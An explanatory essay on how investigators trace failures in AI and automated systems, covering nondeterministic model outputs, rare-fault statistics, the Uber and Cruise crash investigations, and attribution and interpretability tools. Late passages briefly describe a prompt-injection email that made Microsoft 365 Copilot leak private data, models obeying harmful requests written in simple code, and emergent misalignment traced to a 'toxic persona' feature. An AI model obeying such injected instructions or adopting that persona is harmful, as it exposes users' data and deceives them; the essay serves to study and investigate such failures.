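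In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) collected similar cases from the road. A vision system might fail to recognise a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident, or a traffic sign partly hidden by a branch. Engineers usually respond by adding examples of the failed case to the training data. Cummings doubts that they can ever add enough, because each new sensor or set of conditions requires more data. Vision systems have improved since she wrote, but developers still cannot list in advance every scene a car will encounter.

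Users sometimes discover by chance a change that stops an error. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) describes how a ten-year-old boy unlocked his mother's iPhone X with his own face. She had registered her face indoors at night. When she registered it again in different light, her son could no longer unlock the phone. This was a good counterfactual test, and it points to the lighting, but it doesn't explain which similarities between the two faces led the software to match them.

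People may disagree about the kind of fault even when a model's output is plainly wrong. When asked how many eyes a foot has, OpenAI's older model GPT-3 answered two. Chanda and Banerjee attribute this to missing information, since people seldom write down that feet have no eyes. A learned shortcut would explain the answer equally well, because questions that begin "how many eyes" nearly always have a number for an answer. Asking the model whether a foot has eyes could have helped to separate the two explanations. If it had answered no, it had the information, and the wording of the first question caused the error.

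### The same question, a different answer

Programmers like to start by making a fault happen again. With a chatbot, typing the same words may not reproduce it, mostly because the software picks each token partly at random. Developers can switch off this randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same question often gets different answers, although in theory it should get the same one every time.

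The difficulty begins with rounding. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit format that language models commonly use. The next number after 1 that this format can represent is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds any result between the two to one of them.

| Order of addition | First step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
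| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | About 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

The exact sum is 1.0043, which is just over halfway from 1 to 1.0078, so the first order gives 1.0078 after rounding. In the second order, each small number is too small to change the total. A language model performs vast numbers of such additions for every token.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a graphics chip schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this common explanation, pointing out that a chip can multiply the same two tables of numbers a thousand times and get exactly the same result. The order changes with the number of requests, because a server handles requests in batches and its software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. One customer's question can therefore change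 the rounding in another customer's answer, although no information passes between them.

To measure the effect, the company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

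Rounding can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model then builds the rest of its answer on the token it picked. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities varied considerably across several types of chip when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly at all near 0 or 1.

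The differences can affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models on the same problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one model that reasons at length had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With so few problems, one changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same model was about one point. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost vanished on both sets. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by more than ten percentage points between runs.

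Companies can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the repeatable software. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), commercial services still don't promise identical answers, and providers may also update a model or replace low-level code without announcing it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model running on the user's own computer reproduces its output exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

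All this weakens the counterfactual test, an investigator's most useful tool. Suppose a fault appears in eight answers out of 1,000, as "New York City" did. An engineer changes one line of the prompt, asks 20 times and doesn't see the fault. This is almost no evidence that the line caused it, because even without the change, the chance of 20 answers without the fault is 85% (0.992²⁰).

In principle, the company that runs the server can explain the variation. The same batch on the same machine with the same software will normally give the same result, so engineers with a complete enough log could repeat the failure. The user can't do this because she doesn't know who else was using the service at the time.

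### Rare faults

How many clean answers would the engineer need? Let p be the true rate of a fault and n the number of independent answers she checks. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give her a clean sheet less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate of eight in 1,000, the engineer needs about 375 clean answers, not 20.

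Medical researchers use the rule to work out what a planned study could show. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, the researchers planned for 1,250 patients on the drug, a number they considered feasible within two years. If none of those patients had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. However, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. OpenAI had no release test for flattery in GPT-4o, so good results on its other tests, however many, could not have shown how rare flattery was. The rule also assumes that the answers are independent and collected under the conditions of real use. The same arithmetic explains why a carmaker needs so many miles to show that a car is safe.

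Many faults are harder to detect than this, because they make an existing error more common instead of producing a new one. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are bad on an ordinary day. A fault then affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing error touched at first, and raises the rate of bad answers among those requests to 20%. The overall rate becomes

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 20% = 5.12%.

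The people affected get four times as many bad answers, while the average rises by about one part in forty. To detect the rise, engineers could grade a sample of answers from before the fault and an equal sample from after it. They might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the usual formula for the size of each sample is

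n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen risk and power. The expression in square brackets measures the random noise in the two samples. The difference between the rates is only 0.0012, and the formula divides by its square, so n comes to about 520,000. A person who graded one answer a minute would need almost ten working years to grade both samples. An automatic grader is much faster, but its own error rate could easily exceed a tenth of a percentage point.

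| Share of requests affected | Overall rate of bad answers | Graded answers needed in each sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 5.12% | About 520,000 |
| 2% | 5.3% | About 85,000 |
| 16% | 7.4% | About 1,600 |
| 100% | 20% | About 70 |

The last row also applies to an engineer who can pick out the affected requests. If the log records which server handled each one, she can compare the faulty servers with the rest and needs only about 70 answers from each group. But she has to think of sorting by server, when she could equally sort by language, country, chip, time of day or length of question. If she tries 100 unrelated groupings at the 5% level, about five will show a significant difference by chance even when nothing is wrong.

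### How much of this is new?

Programmers who maintain large conventional systems may find these complaints familiar, because their programs also break when somebody changes a distant part and have bugs that appear only under heavy load. Such failures can be disastrous even without a learned model. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code had started running again.

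The objection is right about rare faults. The rule of three applies equally to drugs, parachutes and payroll software. Chatbots are harder to monitor, mainly because a bad answer is seldom as obvious as a crash, but that is a difference of degree. The objection is also right about irreproducible answers. Rounding has always depended on the order of addition, and bugs that depend on a server's load have long existed. Language models are unusually sensitive, since one changed token can change the rest of a long answer, yet Thinking Machines Lab found the cause of the irreproducibility and removed it with normal engineering.

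Conventional programs can be badly entangled too, but programmers have tools that list which parts of the code depend on which others. Sculley and colleagues found that such tools were far less common for data, though better record-keeping can narrow that gap. Entanglement within a neural network is harder to limit. Programmers can often isolate one part of a program from changes elsewhere, but training normally allows no such isolation, because one new batch of examples can shift nearly every weight.

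Underspecification and shortcuts are the problems most likely to be new in kind. Two conventional programs can also pass the same tests and still differ, and many rest on false assumptions, but somebody wrote those assumptions down. The ticket machine's rule about passengers over 65 was wrong, but anyone who read it could work out what the machine would charge in a case nobody had tested. Nobody wrote the skin-cancer model's reliance on ink into its code. Similarly, two copies of BERT with the same training program and test score differed in how they treated women and doctors, though nobody had decided that they should.

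The difficulty of tracing an error within a learned model matters less often than it may seem, because the model is a small part of most products. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. Chanda and Banerjee accordingly look for faults in a system's inputs before they blame its processing. This order also makes sense for investigators, because a broken data feed or a wrong setting is easier to check than a theory about the weights, and engineers can usually prove whether it caused the error.

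## How do investigators reconstruct what a system did?

An engineer who suspects a broken data feed or a wrong setting must find out what the system received and did before she can test that suspicion. She preserves the logs and the exact version of the software, builds a timeline and replays the recorded input. She then repeats the replay with one thing changed, and searches back through recent changes for the one that introduced the fault. Any of these steps can fail, and an early failure often makes the later steps impossible.

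The procedure worked unusually well after a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running experimental software from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

### Preserving the evidence

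Uber gave the NTSB data on the whole trip, about 39 minutes on public roads, including what the software had detected and how it had planned to respond. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* identifies the software version as 2018.071.3p1. Uber was still developing the system, so a later version might have behaved differently on the same input.

The Volvo's own recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Alone, they would have shown that the car barely slowed, but not why. Because Uber had not built them, they gave NTSB an independent check on Uber's figures for the car's motion, and the two sets agreed. NTSB had no comparable check on Uber's record of what the software had detected. A basic vehicle record can be enough to answer a narrower question, as when data on the accelerator pedal's position changed the account of the Katy crash.

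Evidence like this is easy to lose. A recorder may overwrite old data, or an engineer may install an update before anyone has copied the previous version.

### Building the timeline

Uber's car used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its label and its earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Detecting motion takes at least two sightings, so an object with a new label could appear stationary. The software always treated an "other" object as stationary.

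| Time before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 seconds | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 seconds | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Stationary |
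| 2.5 seconds | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 seconds | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. An alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, as the software began to slow the car gently. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if hard braking could not prevent the collision. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

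The NTSB's figures allow a rough check of whether the delay mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Tempe police calculated that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance was therefore 19.3² / (2 × 9), or about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

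Because of a short communication delay, investigators could not tell even from this timeline whether the slowdown had begun before the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

Video can also understate how well a person at the scene could see. The woman first appears in the footage about two seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggested. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

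### Replaying the crash with something changed

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded input through the software again. They need the raw sensor data, the original software and its settings. If the failure recurs, they can run counterfactual tests on it.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that the sensors captured enough information to avoid the crash.

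Uber's test does not show which fault mattered most, because the company had changed several things at once. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it no longer delayed braking. To isolate the effect of the lost positions, Uber could have restored them in the original version and changed nothing else. The company also ran the test itself, using the crash that had prompted some of the changes. Success on that crash is weaker evidence than success on similar cases the engineers had never seen.

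A replay also becomes unrealistic once the software does something different. If the car had braked four seconds earlier, every later camera image would have been taken from a different place. Engineers can use the recording to find out when the new software would brake, but they need a simulation to estimate what would happen next.

Volvo ran such a simulation for its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a steady speed.

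### Searching back through changes

If a system used to work, engineers can look for the change that broke it. Suppose a company has made 1,000 changes since the last version known to work. An engineer tests the version halfway through. If it fails, one of the first 500 changes caused the fault, and if it works, one of the last 500 did. She keeps halving the range this way and finds the change after ten tests.

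Investigators can find the cause of a failure most easily when it is a recent change that they can read. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, xAI attributed this to a change to the system prompt that specified how Grok should respond on a political topic.

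Intermittent faults make the search much harder. If a fault appears in as few as eight of every 1,000 answers, the engineer needs about 375 clean answers to clear one version, and she has up to a 5% chance of passing a faulty one. One mistake sends her to the wrong half of the list. If all ten versions she tests are faulty, her chance of making no mistake is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The search can also mislead her if two changes cause the fault together, and she can't start it without a version that worked. At Tempe, the rule that discarded earlier positions was part of the design. Engineers searching through recent changes would have found the rule only if an earlier version had lacked it.

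### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver had struck her and thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to examine the crash and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how the company had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reviews with a California regulator, with parts of the technical one blacked out.

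The taxi had recorded detailed data from its cameras, lidar and wheels. Exponent found that the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and began moving again 0.05 seconds later. The software used the last known positions of nearby objects to work out where an impact had occurred. The woman was so close to the taxi that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and registered a side impact.

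This mistake determined what the taxi did next. The software would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after this side impact it tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong. The taxi dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped only after the software detected that one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

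Exponent also found that the software's repeated failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the taxi's second movement, because after a collision the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person. The movement depended instead on her position.

Exponent and Koopman (2024) disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman cites Exponent's own analysis in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and writes that the taxi would have missed her if it had started braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

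She was then about 21.5 feet ahead, and the taxi was travelling at 18.4 mph. If it could brake at 0.9 g, it needed about 12.5 feet to stop, which left a third of a second for the software and brakes to respond. A human could not react that quickly, but a computer might. Exponent may therefore be right that a reasonable human driver would have hit her, and Koopman may also be right that a better machine would not have.

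Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on 24 October.

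The records of what people did were worse than the records of what the car did. The lawyers could not establish conclusively which video Cruise had shown the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and they did not interview the regulators. Cruise's database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene. Two remote-assistance workers had told a Cruise employee what they saw or heard of the crash. By the time the lawyers learned of these two workers, Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply.

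Cruise had also kept control of the physical evidence. Police let the company take the car instead of impounding it, in return for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. Koopman found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve the car's configuration or the communication logs. He advises readers to assume that both reviews present Cruise as favorably as possible. That assumption is sensible for the disputed points and the redactions, although the reviews also contain findings that hurt the company.

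### Fault trees and missing controls

A timeline shows the order of events, but investigators still have to decide which ones were causes. They can use a diagram called a fault tree to do this. They put the accident at the top and work backwards through the events that could have produced it. They join events with "AND" if all of them were necessary and with "OR" if any one would have been enough.

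A fault tree for the Tempe crash might have an AND gate at the top, joining the failures of Uber's software, the operator, and Volvo's emergency system to brake in time. The software's failure would have an OR gate beneath it, with three possible causes. The software doesn't detect the pedestrian, it predicts her path wrongly, or it holds back from braking.

Engineers can also use the tree to calculate risk. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 100, and the operator and Volvo's system each miss one in ten. If these failures are independent, all three will occur for one hazard in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). With Volvo's system switched off, the figure rises to one in 1,000.

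But the failures may not be independent. People tend to stop watching a machine that usually works, which is called automation complacency. The NTSB found that the operator had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. If she missed the same share of hazards, the risk would be about one in 300.

Fault trees work best when something breaks. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the San Francisco crash. In both cases, the equipment seems to have worked as designed.

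Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an approach that suits such accidents better. She treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, regulators, operators and software are each supposed to keep some part of the system within safe limits, and they need information to do so. An accident can happen without any broken part if a control is missing or the person responsible misunderstands the situation. Investigators therefore ask what each of these controllers was meant to prevent, what information it had and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.

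Much of what NTSB found at Tempe fits this approach. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but it rarely checked the footage. It had also stopped putting a second operator in each car and had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing, and NHTSA only invited them to submit assessments of their own safety.

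However, Leveson's approach can produce a very long list of controls, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always think of another one that would have helped. The approach does not by itself show which one deserves funding.

### Is there a root cause?

Engineers usually use "root cause" to mean the deepest cause that somebody can correct. The idea is useful because a company needs to know what to fix. In one of Microsoft's incidents, an expired key took down a cloud service, and few people would object to calling the expired key the root cause.

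Critics, including Leveson, reply that the search for causes has no natural end. Uber's car did not brake in time partly because its software delayed braking for a second. Uber had added the delay because it feared false alarms. Uber could test this software on public roads because Arizona did not review such tests in advance. Where investigators stop determines whether they blame Uber's operator for using a phone or Arizona's government for its rules.

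An accident usually has several causes without which it would not have happened, so finding one does not settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel correctly observed that the San Francisco accident would not have happened without the driver of the Nissan, but the taxi also would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed where it was.

Exponent said it could not assign a single root cause to the whole incident, but it named the false detection of a side impact as the root cause of the taxi's second movement. A root cause is easier to name for such a narrow event, but the choice is still partly arbitrary. Exponent called the error in the map only a contributing factor, yet by its own account the taxi would not have needed to change position if the map had been right. Investigators could test this by replaying the recording with a corrected map.

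### Investigating AI agents

AI agents, which browse the web or run code on their own, may act through many tools that their developers do not control, so their failures can be harder to reconstruct than car crashes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan) describes three types of cause and the records investigators need to test for each.

| Type of cause | What it covers | Records that help to test for it |
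| --- | --- | --- |
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and the code that connects the model to its tools | System prompt, documentation, change logs, logs from the connecting code |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | User's prompt, web pages and other material the agent received, versions and errors of its tools |
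| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

The model's reasoning and actions can also help test for the other two types. To rerun an incident, investigators need the same version of the model and the settings that control its randomness. They should also have the exact web pages and other results the agent received, because a live search may return something different a week later.

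The paper illustrates cognitive errors with an agent that has to add a payment service to a website. The agent might overlook existing code, which is a failure of observation. It might treat a monthly subscription as a single payment, which is a failure of understanding. It might build its own form for card details when a safer one is available, which is a bad decision. Or it might plan well but leave error handling out of its code.

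The framework is most useful for showing what evidence is missing. In 2025 researchers found that an attacker could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public information does not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish the instructions from its user's requests or did distinguish them and followed them anyway. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of how Microsoft had changed its defences.

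The paper uses "cognitive error" as a label for behaviour and does not claim that agents think like people. Some models comply with a harmful request if the user writes it in a simple code. Calling this a failure of understanding may help investigators find similar cases, but it doesn't explain what in the model's weights caused it. The model's written reasoning may not reveal the cause either, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

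### What the records cannot supply

The same limit applies to Tempe. Investigators could fully explain why the predicted path kept resetting, because Uber's engineers had written the rule that discarded earlier positions. They could only partly explain the labels. According to NTSB, the software did not label the woman as a pedestrian because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks. That does not explain why it kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

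Organisational causes are often easier to establish, because employees can explain their decisions and companies keep messages and plans. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of who approved a change, which safeguards were in place and what risks the company had assumed. Without these records, investigators may know what a system did but not why the company thought it was ready for use.

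Privacy limits what companies can keep about their users. In 2025 Anthropic stored users' inputs and Claude's outputs for 30 days by default, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. A 30-day limit can leave investigators little time. The first of Claude's three faults in 2025 began on 5 August, so records from that day would have expired on 4 September, days after Anthropic opened its investigation.

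Companies can remove names from the logs, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that identify people in supposedly anonymous data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan suggest that companies keep logs for a short time by default, and longer when an incident needs more investigation or the system is used for something riskier, such as financial decisions. This would protect most users' privacy reasonably well, but companies would still lose evidence of faults that nobody notices before the logs are deleted.

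Developers also regularly replace their models, and an investigator who gets access to the successor is testing a different system. Keeping the old weights may not be enough to reproduce the system's answers, because they can also depend on the chips, the surrounding software and the settings. If the developer has deleted the model, a complete log can still show what it did, but nobody can rerun the case with one thing changed to find out why.

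## Can looking inside the model, or asking it, reveal the cause?

If the developer of a faulty system has kept both the model and its training data, its engineers can look for the internal cause and the origin in the model itself. The software that monitors running systems gives them little help. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, found that such software detects problems far more readily than it diagnoses them, and that engineers still search for causes largely by hand.

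Other tools mark the parts of an input that affected the output, or search for the training examples that influenced it. Interpretability researchers try to understand the calculations inside the model. An investigator can also read the model's own explanation of its answer.

### Marking the parts of the input

The engineer who investigated the apple-grading machine noticed the white spots by eye. In a less obvious case she might have used a saliency map, a copy of the photograph that highlights the pixels with the most effect on the model's score. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the score for a photograph x, the map is

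E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. For a model with only two inputs and a score of 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the map is (3, 0.5), so a small change in the first input has six times the effect of the same change in the second. Gradient maps of real photographs tend to look grainy, and researchers have invented variants that look cleaner. One of them, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it works back through the network from the score to the pixels.

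Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as the learned weights disappear. Plain gradient maps did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random.

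Some methods gave mixed results. In maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, the outline of a bird remained visible after researchers had randomized much of the network. But almost as soon as the randomizing began, the maps stopped matching the originals on which pixels counted for or against the answer. An engineer who only looked at the picture could easily have missed this.

The researchers also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, although the network had learned nothing about digits in general. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. People probably find such maps convincing because the maps highlight the object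 they would look at themselves.

Later studies partly defended saliency methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified do produce different maps when the model's weights are scrambled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task may have distorted the original results. Its experiments used images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one model trained to recognise the shape and another the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the scrambling test as necessary but not sufficient. A method that fails is no use for debugging, but one that passes may still give wrong maps, and for most images nobody knows what the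 correct map would be.

Even a correct map shows where the model was sensitive but not why. A map could have led the engineer to the white spot, but her counterfactual test gave stronger evidence.

### Tracing an output to its training data

If the training photographs of apples had survived, the engineer could have removed one, retrained the model and seen whether the score changed. Testing every photograph this way would take one training run for each. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a photograph without retraining the model.

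Let z be a training example and z′ the output under investigation. L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The influence of z on z′ is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) lists how quickly the loss on the training example changes as each weight increases, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the output. H, the Hessian, describes how quickly these slopes change, averaged over the training data. Multiplying the example's slopes by the inverse of H gives an estimated shift in the weights. Dividing I by the number of training examples then estimates how much higher the loss on z′ would be if the developer had left z out.

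Suppose a courier company's model has a single weight, θ, and predicts a delivery time of θ days for every parcel. Its training data are 100 parcels that took five days on average, and the loss is ½(θ − actual time)². Training sets θ to 5, and H is 1. One training parcel took nine days, so the slope of its loss is 5 − 9 = −4. A new parcel takes seven days, which gives a slope of −2. The influence is (−2) × 1 × (−4) = 8. Dividing by 100 gives the estimated rise in the new parcel's loss if the nine-day parcel is removed, which is 0.08. Retraining without that parcel confirms the estimate, as θ falls to 4.96 and the loss on the new parcel rises from 2 to 2.08.

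The Hessian of a language model with seven billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. It is far too large to compute and invert, so researchers approximate it. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied one approximation to models with up to 52 billion weights.

The formula also makes assumptions that usually fail for neural networks, such as that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for neural networks do not approximate full retraining. Roughly, they estimate how the finished model would shift if its developer gave the example less weight while keeping the other predictions close to what they were. They can also miss the effect of a group of examples. If the training data contain 50 copies of a false claim, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy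 may get a low score even though together they cause the error.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews mixed results for influence methods on large models. In a 2025 study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. Another 2025 study found that an influence method was worse than a standard keyword search at finding text that stated a fact. But these studies didn't check whether the models had learned the facts from those documents.

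Sindlinger and colleagues checked this by training small language models twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong, since the missing sentences probably accounted for the difference. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained it. For the pattern in "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, and for facts it reached 35% in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia.

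Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France.

The retraining also raises the possibility that some outputs don't come from a small set of sentences. The model trained on the full Wikipedia text got about 660 of the 3,221 facts supported by that text right. When it was retrained without the sentences that connected the two halves of each fact, it lost 261 of these but still got about 400 right. The filter may have missed some sentences, because people and places go by many names. The model may also have inferred or guessed some answers from related text. Either way, an investigator may be unable to trace a false claim to one document or even a few.

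These models were small, and the researchers trained each with only one random seed. Different attribution methods may also point to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method whose result suits them.

### Features and pathways inside the model

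A single unit in a network often takes part in several unrelated tasks, so looking at units one by one is not very informative. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the units' activity as a much larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas and another to capital cities.

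In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They built a replacement model with 30 million features that approximately reproduces Claude's calculations. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features strengthened which others to produce the answer.

When the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly answered Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct shortcut also contributed. Because the graph describes the replacement model and not Claude itself, the researchers then intervened in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals.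 When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. These counterfactual tests inside the model are much better evidence than the graph alone.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this is their judgement and not a measured success rate. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement also copies Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, that it did not understand how models do most of the things they do.

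Features have also helped to explain a side effect of training. If developers train a language model further on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, it may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the feature in GPT-4o that most effectively pushed the original model towards such answers. In the model's training text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". On this account, narrow training strengthens a type of character that the model had already learned to imitate.

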